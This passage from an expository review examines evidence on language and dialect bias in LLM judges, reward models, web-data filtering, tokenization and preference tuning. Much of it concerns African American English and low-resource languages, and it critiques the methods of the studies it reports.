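Suppose a judge is right 90 per cent of the time when the English answer is correct and 70 per cent of the time when the Hindi answer is correct. The difference, 20 points, is its English preference. When the Hindi answer is correct, the judge wrongly picks English 30 per cent of the time, so if the two cases are equally common, it picks English 60 per cent of the time overall. An unbiased judge would pick English 50 per cent of the time.

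When the question was in English, most judges preferred the English answer. This could partly be a preference for answers in the same language as the question, which is often reasonable in a chatbot. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still preferred English almost every time, while M-Prometheus almost always preferred the other language. For some of the other judges, the preference depended on which language it was. The evidence for a general preference for English is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

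GPT-5.1's results are also less certain than the others'. To save money, the researchers tested it with the answers in only one order, and judges often favour an answer because of its position, regardless of its content. They tested the other six judges in both orders and averaged the results.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that 10 to 14 per cent of verdicts changed when the language of the material changed, even though the prompt included an instruction not to favour any language. It recommends several checks, including swapping the order of the answers and giving the judge two answers with the same meaning. Given an English answer and its Hindi translation, for example, an unbiased judge should call a tie or pick each about equally often.

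### Whether the two results conflict

The first team found higher scores for languages with less text, and the second found that judges often prefer English. Both results can be true because they come from different tests. Both tests included Aya Expanse. When it scored answers one at a time, it gave Hindi an average of 4.32 and English 3.84 across the four types of request. Yet it preferred English almost every time it compared answers in two languages. If it compared answers by scoring each one separately, it should have preferred Hindi to English.

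One possible reason is that a judge that sees both answers relies more on the one it can process better, while a judge that sees only the Hindi answer has nothing to compare it with. Neither team tested this explanation.

The quality of the answers may matter too. Suppose a scorer is worse at telling good answers from bad ones in Hindi than in English. It may score bad Hindi answers too high and good ones too low, so the Hindi scores would be closer together than the English ones.

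| | English | Hindi | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 4.6 | 4.2 | −0.4 |
| Bad answer | 2.0 | 2.8 | +0.8 |

A tester who used only bad answers would conclude that the scorer scores Hindi too high, while one who used only good answers would conclude that it scores Hindi too low. Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored only the worse answers, so their results fit this explanation. The small spread of the Hindi scores also fits, as does Skywork-LLaMA-8B's lower pairwise accuracy in Hindi (85 per cent on the safety requests, compared with 93 per cent in English).

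A tester could have the same judges score good and bad answers one at a time, then compare pairs of the same answers across languages. The tester should present each question in both languages and each pair of answers in both orders.

### Earlier reports of lower scores

Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite four earlier papers as evidence that judges give lower scores to text in low-resource languages, but at least two of them mainly measured something else. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024), for example, tested how consistently models rate the toxicity of statements in different dialects, not how they rate the quality of answers.

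The other is *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* by Fu and Liu (2025), who gave five judges correct answers in 25 languages. Their main finding is that verdicts on the same answer often differ between languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3 and less consistency in low-resource languages. A judge that wrongly rejects more correct answers in Telugu than in English could produce this result, but so could one that makes as many mistakes in both languages but on different answers.

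A low kappa can also exaggerate the inconsistency. Kappa is

κ = (*P* − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

where *P* is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67 per cent of the answers, so chance agreement was already 0.9767² + 0.0233² = 0.954. Its kappa was only 0.14, but working backwards gives an observed agreement of 96 per cent. GPT-4o had a much higher kappa of 0.54 on a set of summaries, but accepted only 65.57 per cent of them, which implies 79 per cent agreement. Testers should report the observed agreement alongside kappa.

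*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's scores with 20,000 human judgements in eight languages. GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, so this study also gives no clear support for lower scores. The paper recommends checking GPT-4's scores against native speakers' judgements, especially for low-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet.

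Mehrabi and colleagues found that the prompt can change whether judges score English above or below low-resource languages. They had four judges score mostly human-written reference answers in 27 languages. On question answering with a basic prompt, English answers scored 0.245 points higher on average than answers in low-resource languages. When the instructions were in the language of the answer, English answers scored 0.258 points lower. Gemma gave unusually low scores with the basic prompt, so one judge may account for much of the reversal. The answers also came from different datasets in different languages, so English and low-resource answers were not always translations of each other.

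There is therefore fairly good evidence that scorers are too generous to weak answers in languages with less text, at least for the languages and models that Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested. It is still unclear whether scorers rate good answers in these languages too high or too low.

### How much unfamiliarity explains

Both teams tested whether a scorer's unfamiliarity with the text explains its bias. Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured how surprising each answer was to the model underlying each reward model by summing the negative log probabilities of the answer's tokens. For one Llama-based model, the total averaged 3,603 in English and 9,441 in Hebrew for the same content. Across the 23 languages, higher totals correlated with higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 for the reward models combined and between 0.35 and 0.67 for each model alone.

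Adding the language as a second predictor alongside surprise significantly improved the prediction of scores in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and type of request, so surprise was only part of the explanation. Within a single language, more surprising reasoning answers tended to get higher scores, but in three of the four reward models, more surprising chat answers tended to get lower scores. Total surprise also rises with the length of the answer, so the results within a language could partly reflect a preference for longer or shorter answers.

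In comparisons by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, judges instead tended to prefer the less surprising answer. The correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so surprise accounted for roughly 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in preference. Language still affected preference when answers were equally surprising, and for M-Prometheus this effect was largest in languages such as Yoruba. GPT-4.1 reworded the answers to fit each judge's style before the researchers measured surprise, and errors in the rewording could make surprise seem less important than it is.

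These results count against the simplest exposure explanation, in which unfamiliar text always gets a lower score. They don't show that prestige explains the rest, because the effect of language could also come from the writing system, translation quality or how developers trained the scorer. English has both the most text and very high standing, so a preference for English could come from exposure, prestige or both.

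### Reward models and African American English

Comparing AAE with SAE is a better test of prestige, because both are English but differ greatly in social standing. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer. They converted the requests and answers from SAE to AAE using rules that changed the grammar and then respelled words to reflect AAE pronunciation.

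On average, the models ranked 78 per cent of the SAE pairs correctly. Their accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on the AAE pairs, so they made about a fifth more mistakes. All 17 did worse on AAE, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. In one example, the SAE request is "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", and a model correctly scores a refusal higher than an answer that gives a PIN. When the request is in AAE, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model scores the answer with the PIN higher.

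Mire and colleagues did not test misspelt SAE, so unfamiliar spelling could explain part of the drop. They also assumed that the better answer was still better after conversion. If a conversion error garbled the better answer, the model would be marked wrong for choosing the other one.

The researchers then tested whether the models score the same text lower in AAE. For the converted answers, every model preferred SAE, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) from 0.44 to 1.03. The models preferred SAE answers whether the request was in SAE or AAE, with effects between 0.34 and 0.85 for AAE requests.

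Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE. A preference for SAE replies could therefore match what some users want, but that would not justify lower accuracy on AAE requests and answers.

### Converted answers and real tweets

The preference for SAE largely disappeared when Mire and colleagues used text that people had written. They scored 2,365 pairs, mostly the AAE tweets and SAE rewrites from Groenwold and colleagues. Six models preferred SAE, nine preferred AAE and two showed no significant preference. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of SAE to 0.65 in favour of AAE.

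A preference for AAE is surprising because the AAE tweets contain more swearing, and it is evidence against the idea that reward models always penalise AAE.

The reward models may have been reacting to unnatural dialect in the converted answers. AAE speakers rated social media posts that had gone through the same respelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. But the converted answers and the tweets also differ in format, because the chatbot answers follow a request and the researchers scored the tweets without one. Reward models learn to score answers, so their scores for a tweet on its own may not mean much.

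The experiment covers only two of the four combinations needed to separate these explanations.

| | AAE converted by rule | AAE written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers to a request | All 17 models prefer SAE | Not tested |
| Tweets with no request | Not tested | 6 prefer SAE, 9 prefer AAE, 2 neither |

AAE speakers could rewrite a few hundred of the chatbot answers to fill the top right cell, and a tester could convert the SAE versions of the tweets into AAE by rule to fill the bottom left one. If the models score SAE higher in both left cells but neither right cell, the conversion is responsible. The format is responsible if they score SAE higher in both top cells but neither bottom cell, perhaps because the models have learned that chatbot answers should be formal.

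In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, real tweets had a stronger effect than stories converted into dialect by machine. Testers therefore can't correct for conversion by assuming that it always exaggerates bias.

Elle tested ten other reward models on the hand-written ReDial problems. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the SAE version of a problem and once after the AAE version, so the dialect of the question should not have affected the score.

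| Type of problem | SAE score minus AAE score |
|---|---|
| Programming | 0.43 |
| Arithmetic | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

Eight of the ten models had a significant overall preference, but its direction depended on the type of problem, and the effects for the four types were small (at most 0.25). One Llama-based reward model's average difference also changed from 0.41 in favour of SAE to 0.19 in favour of AAE when it was built on an instruction-tuned version of Llama instead of the original.

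These small, inconsistent effects are compatible with the strong preference that Mire and colleagues found, because Elle changed the dialect of the question and they changed the dialect of the answer. A reward model could give a chatbot's reply a lower score for being in AAE, even if its scores barely change when the user's question is in AAE.

Elle also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The ones found only in the dialect texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, scored higher than the ones found only in SAE texts, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*. This is weak evidence of a preference for dialect, since the words differ in meaning and none is a sensible answer.

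Neither experiment had reward models score AAE answers that speakers had written in reply to ordinary requests, so the evidence that reward models prefer SAE answers applies mainly to converted text. A test of speakers' own answers should also include casual SAE answers. It should report scores for single answers as well as comparisons, because Kondapally and colleagues found that side-by-side rating can enlarge a dialect gap.

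## Tracing the differences to web data and pretraining

The chatbots and reward models in these tests all began as models trained on web text, so some of the differences between varieties may come from that text. Developers use only a small part of what they collect. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the filters behind DCLM-Baseline, a public training corpus, to a sample of Common Crawl, and 2.1 per cent of the text remained.

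Suppose a woman in Atlanta writes a blog in AAE about her church. Before a model can learn from it, a crawler has to find it, a language detector has to label it as English, and it has to pass a block list and a quality classifier. Any of these steps can exclude the blog.

### Crawling and language detection

A crawler starts from a list of addresses and follows links, so it may miss a blog that few sites link to. Common Crawl has tried to widen its coverage of languages. According to Thom Vaughan, an engineer there, 67 people have contributed to a project that added over 4,700 non-English addresses to the starting list. But a crawler can't collect what people only say aloud or send in private messages, and that includes much of AAE.

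The web also represents languages unevenly. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.6 per cent of websites in February 2026, while about 17 per cent of people speak it. Spanish and German each have 6.0 per cent, although Spanish has several times as many speakers.

These figures are for websites, whereas Common Crawl's statistics are for pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* uses those statistics for a 2026 crawl and lists 122 languages that each make up less than 0.1 per cent of pages. Together they can't exceed about 12 per cent of the crawl, although their speakers make up roughly a fifth of the world's population. That fraction is uncertain because the speaker figures are approximate and incomplete.

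Common Crawl assigns each page a main language using a detector that recognises 160 languages. AAE has no category of its own, so the church blog counts as English if the detector gets it right. Developers who want an English corpus then keep the pages that a classifier scores as sufficiently English. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, this step kept 28.2 per cent of the text. Most of the rest was presumably in other languages, but a classifier trained on standard English may also give AAE a low score. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that some filters, including language filters, scored AAE pages lower than SAE ones. Developers can use Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) to check a detector's accuracy on web pages in 109 languages.

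### Block lists

C4, a widely used corpus drawn from Common Crawl, leaves out every page that contains a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. Deas and colleagues counted the documents that a classifier marked as AAE in C4 and in a version without the block list. By their counts, the list removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those marked as AAE.

The list contains only words, not grammatical features, so it can remove AAE only when a document contains a listed word. Song lyrics are one likely reason for the removals, since nearly 15 per cent of the AAE documents in the unfiltered version shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics. The list would also remove the church blog if one post quoted a banned word. The list also changed the kind of AAE that remained. The missing copula, as in *he runnin*, was the most common AAE feature before filtering and far less common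 afterwards.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined the same list and three other filters, looking at mentions of social groups instead of dialect. Two annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of the flagged sentences they checked. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this figure isn't the filters' overall error rate, but it suggests that word lists remove a lot of harmless text.

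### The GPT-3 quality filter

For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random web pages, and favoured pages that resembled the first group. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers.

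Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest, but they add up. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score rose by one point when the share of adults with degrees rose by 17 percentage points, or when house prices doubled. One school might be in a wholly urban county, in an area where 60 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another of the same size and type might be in a wholly rural county, where the figures are 15 per cent and $100,000. The estimates imply that articles from the first school would score about 13 points higher. Together, the characteristics studied explain only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

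Topic mattered more. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. The comparison of schools didn't take topic into account, so rural schools may have scored lower partly because of what their students wrote about. School newspapers are probably mostly in standard English, so the study is better evidence about class and place than about dialect.

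The scores did not track other measures of quality well. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with examiners' marks for English-language essays.

Developers have since moved to other classifiers. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages, was filtered with a classifier trained on a language model's ratings of educational value. The classifier for DCLM-Baseline selects text that resembles instructions and answers.

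### African American English in 12 corpora

Deas and colleagues estimated how much AAE survives these steps by running 12 corpora through a classifier trained on tweets. These are some of the results.

| Corpus | Documents marked as AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 is relatively lightly filtered. Its reported share of AAE may be too low, because the paper's counts (684,099 of 176 million sampled documents) come to 0.39 per cent. FineWeb-Edu contains only the FineWeb pages with the highest educational scores, and AAE is about thirty times rarer there than in FineWeb as a whole.

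Deas and colleagues call AAE underrepresented relative to the US population, which is a demanding standard for written text. AAE's share of everything Americans write online would be a fairer comparison, but there is no good estimate of it.

The classifier also makes many mistakes. Three native AAE speakers checked 1,054 of the C4 texts it had marked as AAE. They found AAE features in 44.7 per cent of the texts to which it gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0 per cent of those to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the texts without AAE features were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The true shares may therefore be less than half of those in the table, unless the classifier also missed a lot of AAE.

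These mistakes also weaken the paper's main result about filters. Deas and colleagues took RedPajama-v2 documents with an AAE probability of at least 0.8, and an equal number that the classifier linked as strongly to white Americans. Of 16 automatic filters, 13 gave the AAE documents lower scores and so would keep SAE more readily. But in C4, fewer than a third of the texts above 0.8 had AAE features. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the low scores may mostly have gone to lists of search terms, which filters should mark down.

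Length is another possible reason, because the AAE documents were about a third shorter on average. Doubling an article's length raised its GPT-3 filter score by 9 points, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that a newer type of quality classifier can also respond to length. Running the 16 filters on matched texts would be a better test of whether they penalise AAE itself, and wouldn't require training a model.

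In another test, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of AAE conversations above AAE tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect AAE more than filtering does.

The AAE that remains in C4 is also a poor sample of how people speak. The annotators thought 51 per cent of the texts with AAE features probably didn't come from native speakers. Most of these looked machine-written, and others were companies' social media posts, including one with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below." The annotators judged 28.9 per cent of the texts inappropriate for a model to write and 24.5 per cent likely to reinforce stereotypes. They hardly agreed about which texts were stereotyped, so the last figure is uncertain. A model trained on such text could learn to caricature AAE, and adding more of it might make the caricature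 worse.

### English filters in other languages

Developers built many of the best-known quality classifiers for English and are now adapting them to other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) machine-translated about five million pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with English classifiers. They trained a small network to predict these scores from the original pages.

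In languages missing from its training data, the new classifier still scored encyclopaedia-style text above ordinary web pages, but it scored both lower than in the languages it was trained on. Developers who used one cut-off for all languages would therefore discard more pages in the missing languages, even if the pages were as good as those in other languages. Sabolčec and colleagues avoided this by keeping the top-scoring 10 per cent of pages in each language. This method doesn't protect dialects that share a label with a standard language, because AAE pages, for example, are still ranked against SAE pages for the English 10 per cent.

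The researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on the selected pages, which did about as well as models trained with existing multilingual filters. On a test of cultural knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.6 per cent when the multilingual classifier selected its training pages and 59.3 per cent when a version of the classifier trained only on English pages did. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to check what an English-only filter removes.

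Languages can need different thresholds even when a classifier works equally well in all of them. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) rated web pages in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish that had all gone through the same collection process. The pages differed between languages, especially in how commercial they were and how much information they contained. They conclude that one threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others, but they didn't train models to test this. They also point out that older rules can fail outright, such as a rule requiring final punctuation in a language that doesn't use it.

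Strict filtering can help even when a language has less text than English. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models learned more from repeated passes over a small set of high-quality pages than from one pass over a larger, less filtered set. But the best filtering threshold for German may not suit other languages, and the tests didn't cover German dialects.

### American and British English

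American and British English both have high prestige, so if a model treats them differently, the cause is more likely to be the amount of text in each. *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compares 1,813 pairs of American and British words in six training corpora. For spelling differences, such as *color* and *colour*, the American share of uses ranged from 73 per cent in Wikipedia to 87 per cent in a collection of books. For different words, such as *vacation* and *holiday*, it ranged from 61 to 75 per cent.

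Tokenizers also split British forms into more pieces. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses an average of 2.65 tokens for an American spelling and 2.77 for a British one, about 4.5 per cent more. Where the two varieties use different words, the British words need 16 per cent more tokens. Length may explain part of this. For example, *catalogue* has two more letters than *catalog*.

Nayeem and Rafiei found that models also prefer American forms in their answers, so a model can treat one variety as the default even when the other carries no stigma. A similar default could explain why models reply to AAE speakers in SAE.

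### How well models predict AAE

If models were trained on too little AAE, they should predict it badly. Elle tested this on nine base models, which have had pretraining but no preference tuning, using the ReDial reasoning problems in AAE and SAE. The test measured loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. Loss rises as *p* falls, from 1.61 when *p* is 0.20 to 2.17 when *p* is 0.114.

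The gap in this example, 0.56 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), is also about the average gap that Elle found between AAE and SAE, so the models typically gave the next AAE token a little over half the probability they gave the next SAE token. All nine models had a higher loss on AAE, with gaps from 0.47 to 0.66.

*Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) reports that base models generally predict dialect less well than the standard variety in languages besides English, including German, Italian and Arabic. It measures loss per character, which is fairer than loss per token when a tokenizer splits dialect words into more pieces.

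High loss on a dialect is good evidence that a model is unfamiliar with it, but doesn't measure any attitude to its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger versions of T5 predicted AAE better but had stronger stereotypes about it, so reducing the loss may not reduce the prejudice.

### What a model would learn from each text

Elle also compared what the base models would learn from the two versions of a problem. During training, each text produces a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust the model's internal numbers to predict that text better. If a model would learn the same thing from two texts, their gradients should point in similar directions. Elle measured how closely the directions matched using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are identical.

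| Text compared with an SAE problem | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|
| A different problem in SAE | 0.57 |
| The same problem with some neighbouring letters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 15 per cent of letters dropped | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

The gradients for an SAE problem and its AAE version were less alike than those for two unrelated SAE problems. Elle takes this as a sign that dialect is harder for models to learn from. However, alternating capitals, which have no social standing, produced an even larger difference, so the measure seems to respond mainly to the form of a text. A different gradient could also be useful, because a model that needs to learn AAE grammar should learn something from an AAE text that it can't learn from the SAE version.

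Elle trained no models and says the experiments can't identify when during training the differences arise. The experiments show how finished base models respond to AAE, but not whether filtering, a shortage of text or something else causes those responses.

### Reading one character at a time

A tokenizer could cause problems by breaking dialect words into unhelpful pieces. Elle found that AAE tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average than their SAE versions. But token counts don't follow a dialect's prestige. When rules were used to convert SAE texts into other dialects, the Appalachian English, AAE and Chicano English versions typically had more tokens than the originals, while the Indian English and Singlish versions had fewer.

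To test whether the splitting causes the accuracy gap, Elle made nine instruction-tuned models read the ReDial problems one character at a time. Both *runnin* and *running* then reach the model as single letters instead of the tokenizer's usual pieces. If the splitting caused the gap between AAE and SAE, the gap should have shrunk. It narrowed in four models and widened in five, with no significant change overall.

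The models' internal states also continued to differ between the varieties. A simple classifier could tell from these states whether a problem was in AAE or SAE at least 86 per cent of the time, compared with at least 99 per cent under normal tokenization and 50 per cent by guessing.

How a tokenizer splits the words in a question is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these accuracy gaps. Tokenization could still have contributed during training, because all nine models learned from text split in the usual way. To rule that out, researchers would have to train a model on characters from the start.

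### The missing experiment

To show that a filter causes dialect bias, researchers would have to change the filter, train a new model on the newly filtered data and measure its bias. No published study seems to have done this, although several have done part of it.

Mohri and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered samples of Common Crawl. Large enough models, trained for long enough, predicted text better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. Developers who followed this result would keep more AAE in their training data, along with more abuse of its speakers. But the researchers tested predictions mainly on cleaned web pages, educational pages and machine-written text, so their results don't show whether the models got better at AAE or more prejudiced against its speakers.

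Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, came closer. They trained a small model on a 100-million-word corpus, then trained a second after adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. The second model showed clearly less preference for stereotyped sentences over their opposites, while repeating an equal number of random sentences reduced the bias only slightly. But they added text instead of changing a filter, and their tests covered stereotypes about groups such as women and ethnic minorities, not dialect. Training one of these models takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with over 500 for the original BERT, so a similar experiment on dialect would be practical.

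Researchers could train one model on filtered pages, another on the same pages plus AAE written by native speakers, and a third on the same pages plus an equal amount of extra SAE. They could measure each model's loss on AAE and run matched guise probing. If the extra AAE reduced both the loss and the negative associations, too little exposure to AAE would be a likely cause of the bias. If it reduced only the loss, the model probably learned the associations from descriptions of AAE speakers on other pages. Researchers could test that by training a fourth model without the pages that contain insults about AAE or its speakers.

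The researchers would need to add far more AAE than web data normally contains. At RedPajama-v2's reported share of 0.18 per cent, a corpus of 100 million words would contain only about 180,000 words of AAE, probably too few to change a model's behaviour measurably.

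## Tracing the differences to preference tuning

A base model that continues a casual message often stays casual, while a chatbot made from it usually answers in standard prose. This change comes from supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and either stage could also change how the model treats different languages and dialects. Researchers can check this by comparing versions of the model saved before and after each stage.

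### Who supplies the preferences

Most public preference data is in English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares nine general-purpose datasets, including its own, and only two contain other languages. Its own dataset has 40,476 comparisons between two answers, of which 19.9 per cent are in 13 languages other than English. Chinese makes up nearly a third of the non-English comparisons, and none of the 13 languages originated in Africa or South Asia.

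More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on the dataset, but about 88 per cent of those who worked on the general English questions were in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia, and none were in Nigeria, Kenya or Singapore. Some of those in the United States may have been AAE speakers, but the processing could still have removed their preferences, because Wang and colleagues collected up to five ratings per comparison and kept the three that agreed most. If three raters preferred an answer in SAE and two preferred one in AAE, the final score could leave out the two who preferred AAE.

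Votes from ordinary users cover more languages. *mR3* (2025) describes about 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The votes cover 126 languages, but 52 per cent are in English, 10 per cent in Polish and only 5 per cent in Chinese.

Developers often fill gaps in preference data by translating English data. *CAPO* (2025) points out that this can carry over the biases of English-speaking raters. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used GPT-5 to translate 3,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, an English dataset rated by GPT-4, into each of five languages, including Swahili and Bengali. The Swahili version therefore contains GPT-4's ratings of English answers and no ratings by Swahili speakers.

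Some newer datasets rely more on native speakers. For *IndoPref* (2025), Indonesian speakers wrote many of the prompts from scratch. But its annotators rated fluency partly by grammatical correctness, which could favour formal Indonesian over colloquial. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used native speakers in France, Italy and Brazil, but required them to know some English and gave them instructions in English.

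American English dominates the English data. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) extends its count of American and British word pairs to 21 public datasets for fine-tuning and preference tuning. American forms were the majority in all 21, making up 76 per cent of uses overall and 80 per cent in the main group of preference datasets. These totals don't show what a model learns, because preference tuning works on the difference between the two answers being compared. If both contain *color*, the model has no reason to avoid *colour*.

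Dialect is almost absent from the preference data behind two open models, OLMo-2-7B and Tülu-3-8B. Kou and colleagues ran their detectors for AAE and Singlish grammar over both datasets and got hits in 0.81 and 0.64 per cent of the prompts, many of them probably false. Where OLMo-2-7B's prompts seemed to contain AAE, the preferred and rejected answers had the same amount of it in 87 per cent of cases, and the average difference was not significant. The data therefore provide almost no direct training signal about dialect. If preference tuning teaches a model to avoid AAE, the model probably generalises from other preferences, such as one for polished prose.

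### Gaps between Englishes in 2023 models

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was the first broad comparison of models before and after tuning. It covered two base models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and four chatbots built on them. In one test, the models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English.

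The base models did about equally well on all three varieties, with gaps of around 1 percentage point. After tuning, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. Most of it appeared during supervised fine-tuning, as these two fine-tuned versions of Mistral show.

| Gain in accuracy from fine-tuning, in points | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenChat | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

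Preference tuning then changed the results much less. Tuning Mistral SFT into Zephyr significantly improved accuracy on American English, but tuning OpenChat into Starling had no significant effect.

The base models guessed only 5 to 8 per cent of the words, which left little room for a gap to appear. Tuning may have revealed differences in understanding that pretraining had already caused. The transcripts are also not matched, since different players gave different hints, and some may have been harder than others.

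Tuning improved the chatbots' performance in several other languages, although the developers had aimed at English. On a reading comprehension test in nine languages, most scores rose and none fell significantly. This is probably because the fine-tuning data for Tülu 2, one of the four chatbots, was accidentally 13.1 per cent non-English, mostly because it included conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Zephyr, whose fine-tuning data was 99.9 per cent English, got significantly worse in six of the nine languages at finding answers in a passage. All four chatbots got worse at that task in Bengali, which made up only 71 of Tülu's 1.3 million examples. These results fit the exposure explanation well.

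Ryan and colleagues also found that chatbots don't always adopt the preferences of the reward models used to train them. Starling's reward model ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The chatbot trained with it did not adopt this ranking, perhaps because questions about countries rarely came up during training. Dialect preferences could also fail to carry over. Mire and colleagues found that reward models score SAE answers higher than the same answers converted to AAE, but a chatbot can learn this preference directly only if it sometimes produces AAE answers during training and the reward model gives them lower scores.

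### English preferences in other languages

More recent experiments suggest that English preference data can improve answers in other languages. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had EuroLLM-9B write 64 answers to each prompt in seven European languages. They scored the answers with a reward model trained only on English preferences, although its underlying model, Qwen3-8B, was multilingual. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, then trained EuroLLM on the pairs with DPO.

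An automatic judge chose the tuned model's answers over the original's more often than not in all seven languages, in 53.8 to 58.4 per cent of comparisons. The gain in English was no larger than in most of the other languages. A second judge chose the tuned model's answers less often, in 51.1 to 56.9 per cent of comparisons. For a smaller model, the second judge favoured the original's answers in Danish and English, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. No speakers of the languages rated the answers.

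Zhang, Basirat and Elliott attribute the success to the fact that DPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter if the reward model scores every Italian answer too high. This doesn't protect dialects, because two answers to the same English question can be in AAE and SAE, and a reward model that prefers SAE will rank the SAE answer higher.

Skills also transfer between languages when developers reward correct answers instead of preferred ones. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning on German problems averaged 71.5 per cent across languages, compared with 62.7 per cent for one trained on English problems. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that English is often not the best language to train in, and that Swahili and Telugu benefit more from data in those languages. But a correct answer to a reasoning problem is the same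 in every language, so these results are weak evidence about whether raters' preferences transfer.

### Retraining a model and probing it again

To find out whether preference tuning changes how a model treats AAE speakers, researchers can do the tuning themselves. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) started from the base version of Llama 3 8B and used Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless answers. They compared three methods, DPO, ORPO and RLOO. DPO and ORPO both learn directly from pairs of answers, but ORPO doesn't need a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. In RLOO, the model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and each answer counts as good or bad relative to the others.

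They then repeated Hofmann and colleagues' matched guise probing. Before tuning, Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with SAE. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. Training for three times as long or using two other preference datasets didn't change it much either. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern, which DPO also left largely intact.

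The table shows how much the trait scores changed on average with matched tweets. A positive number means that the traits moved towards AAE.

| Model and training | Average change |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, DPO | 0.175 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning and then DPO | 0.053 |
| Llama 3, DPO on data translated into AAE | 0.157 |
| Llama 3, DPO on half-translated data | 0.106 |
| Mistral, DPO | 0.044 |

A change of 0.175 makes a trait about 19 per cent more likely after AAE text relative to SAE text, which is not negligible. But if good and bad traits rise together, the stereotype stays the same.

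DPO changed the scores less when the model had been fine-tuned first, and Barnhart and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "calcifies" a model's biases. A simpler possibility is that a base model hasn't learned to answer requests, so DPO has to change it a great deal, whereas a fine-tuned model needs less adjustment of any kind. The average change in scores for prompts that named a race also shrank, from −0.365 to −0.032, so the effect is not specific to covert bias.

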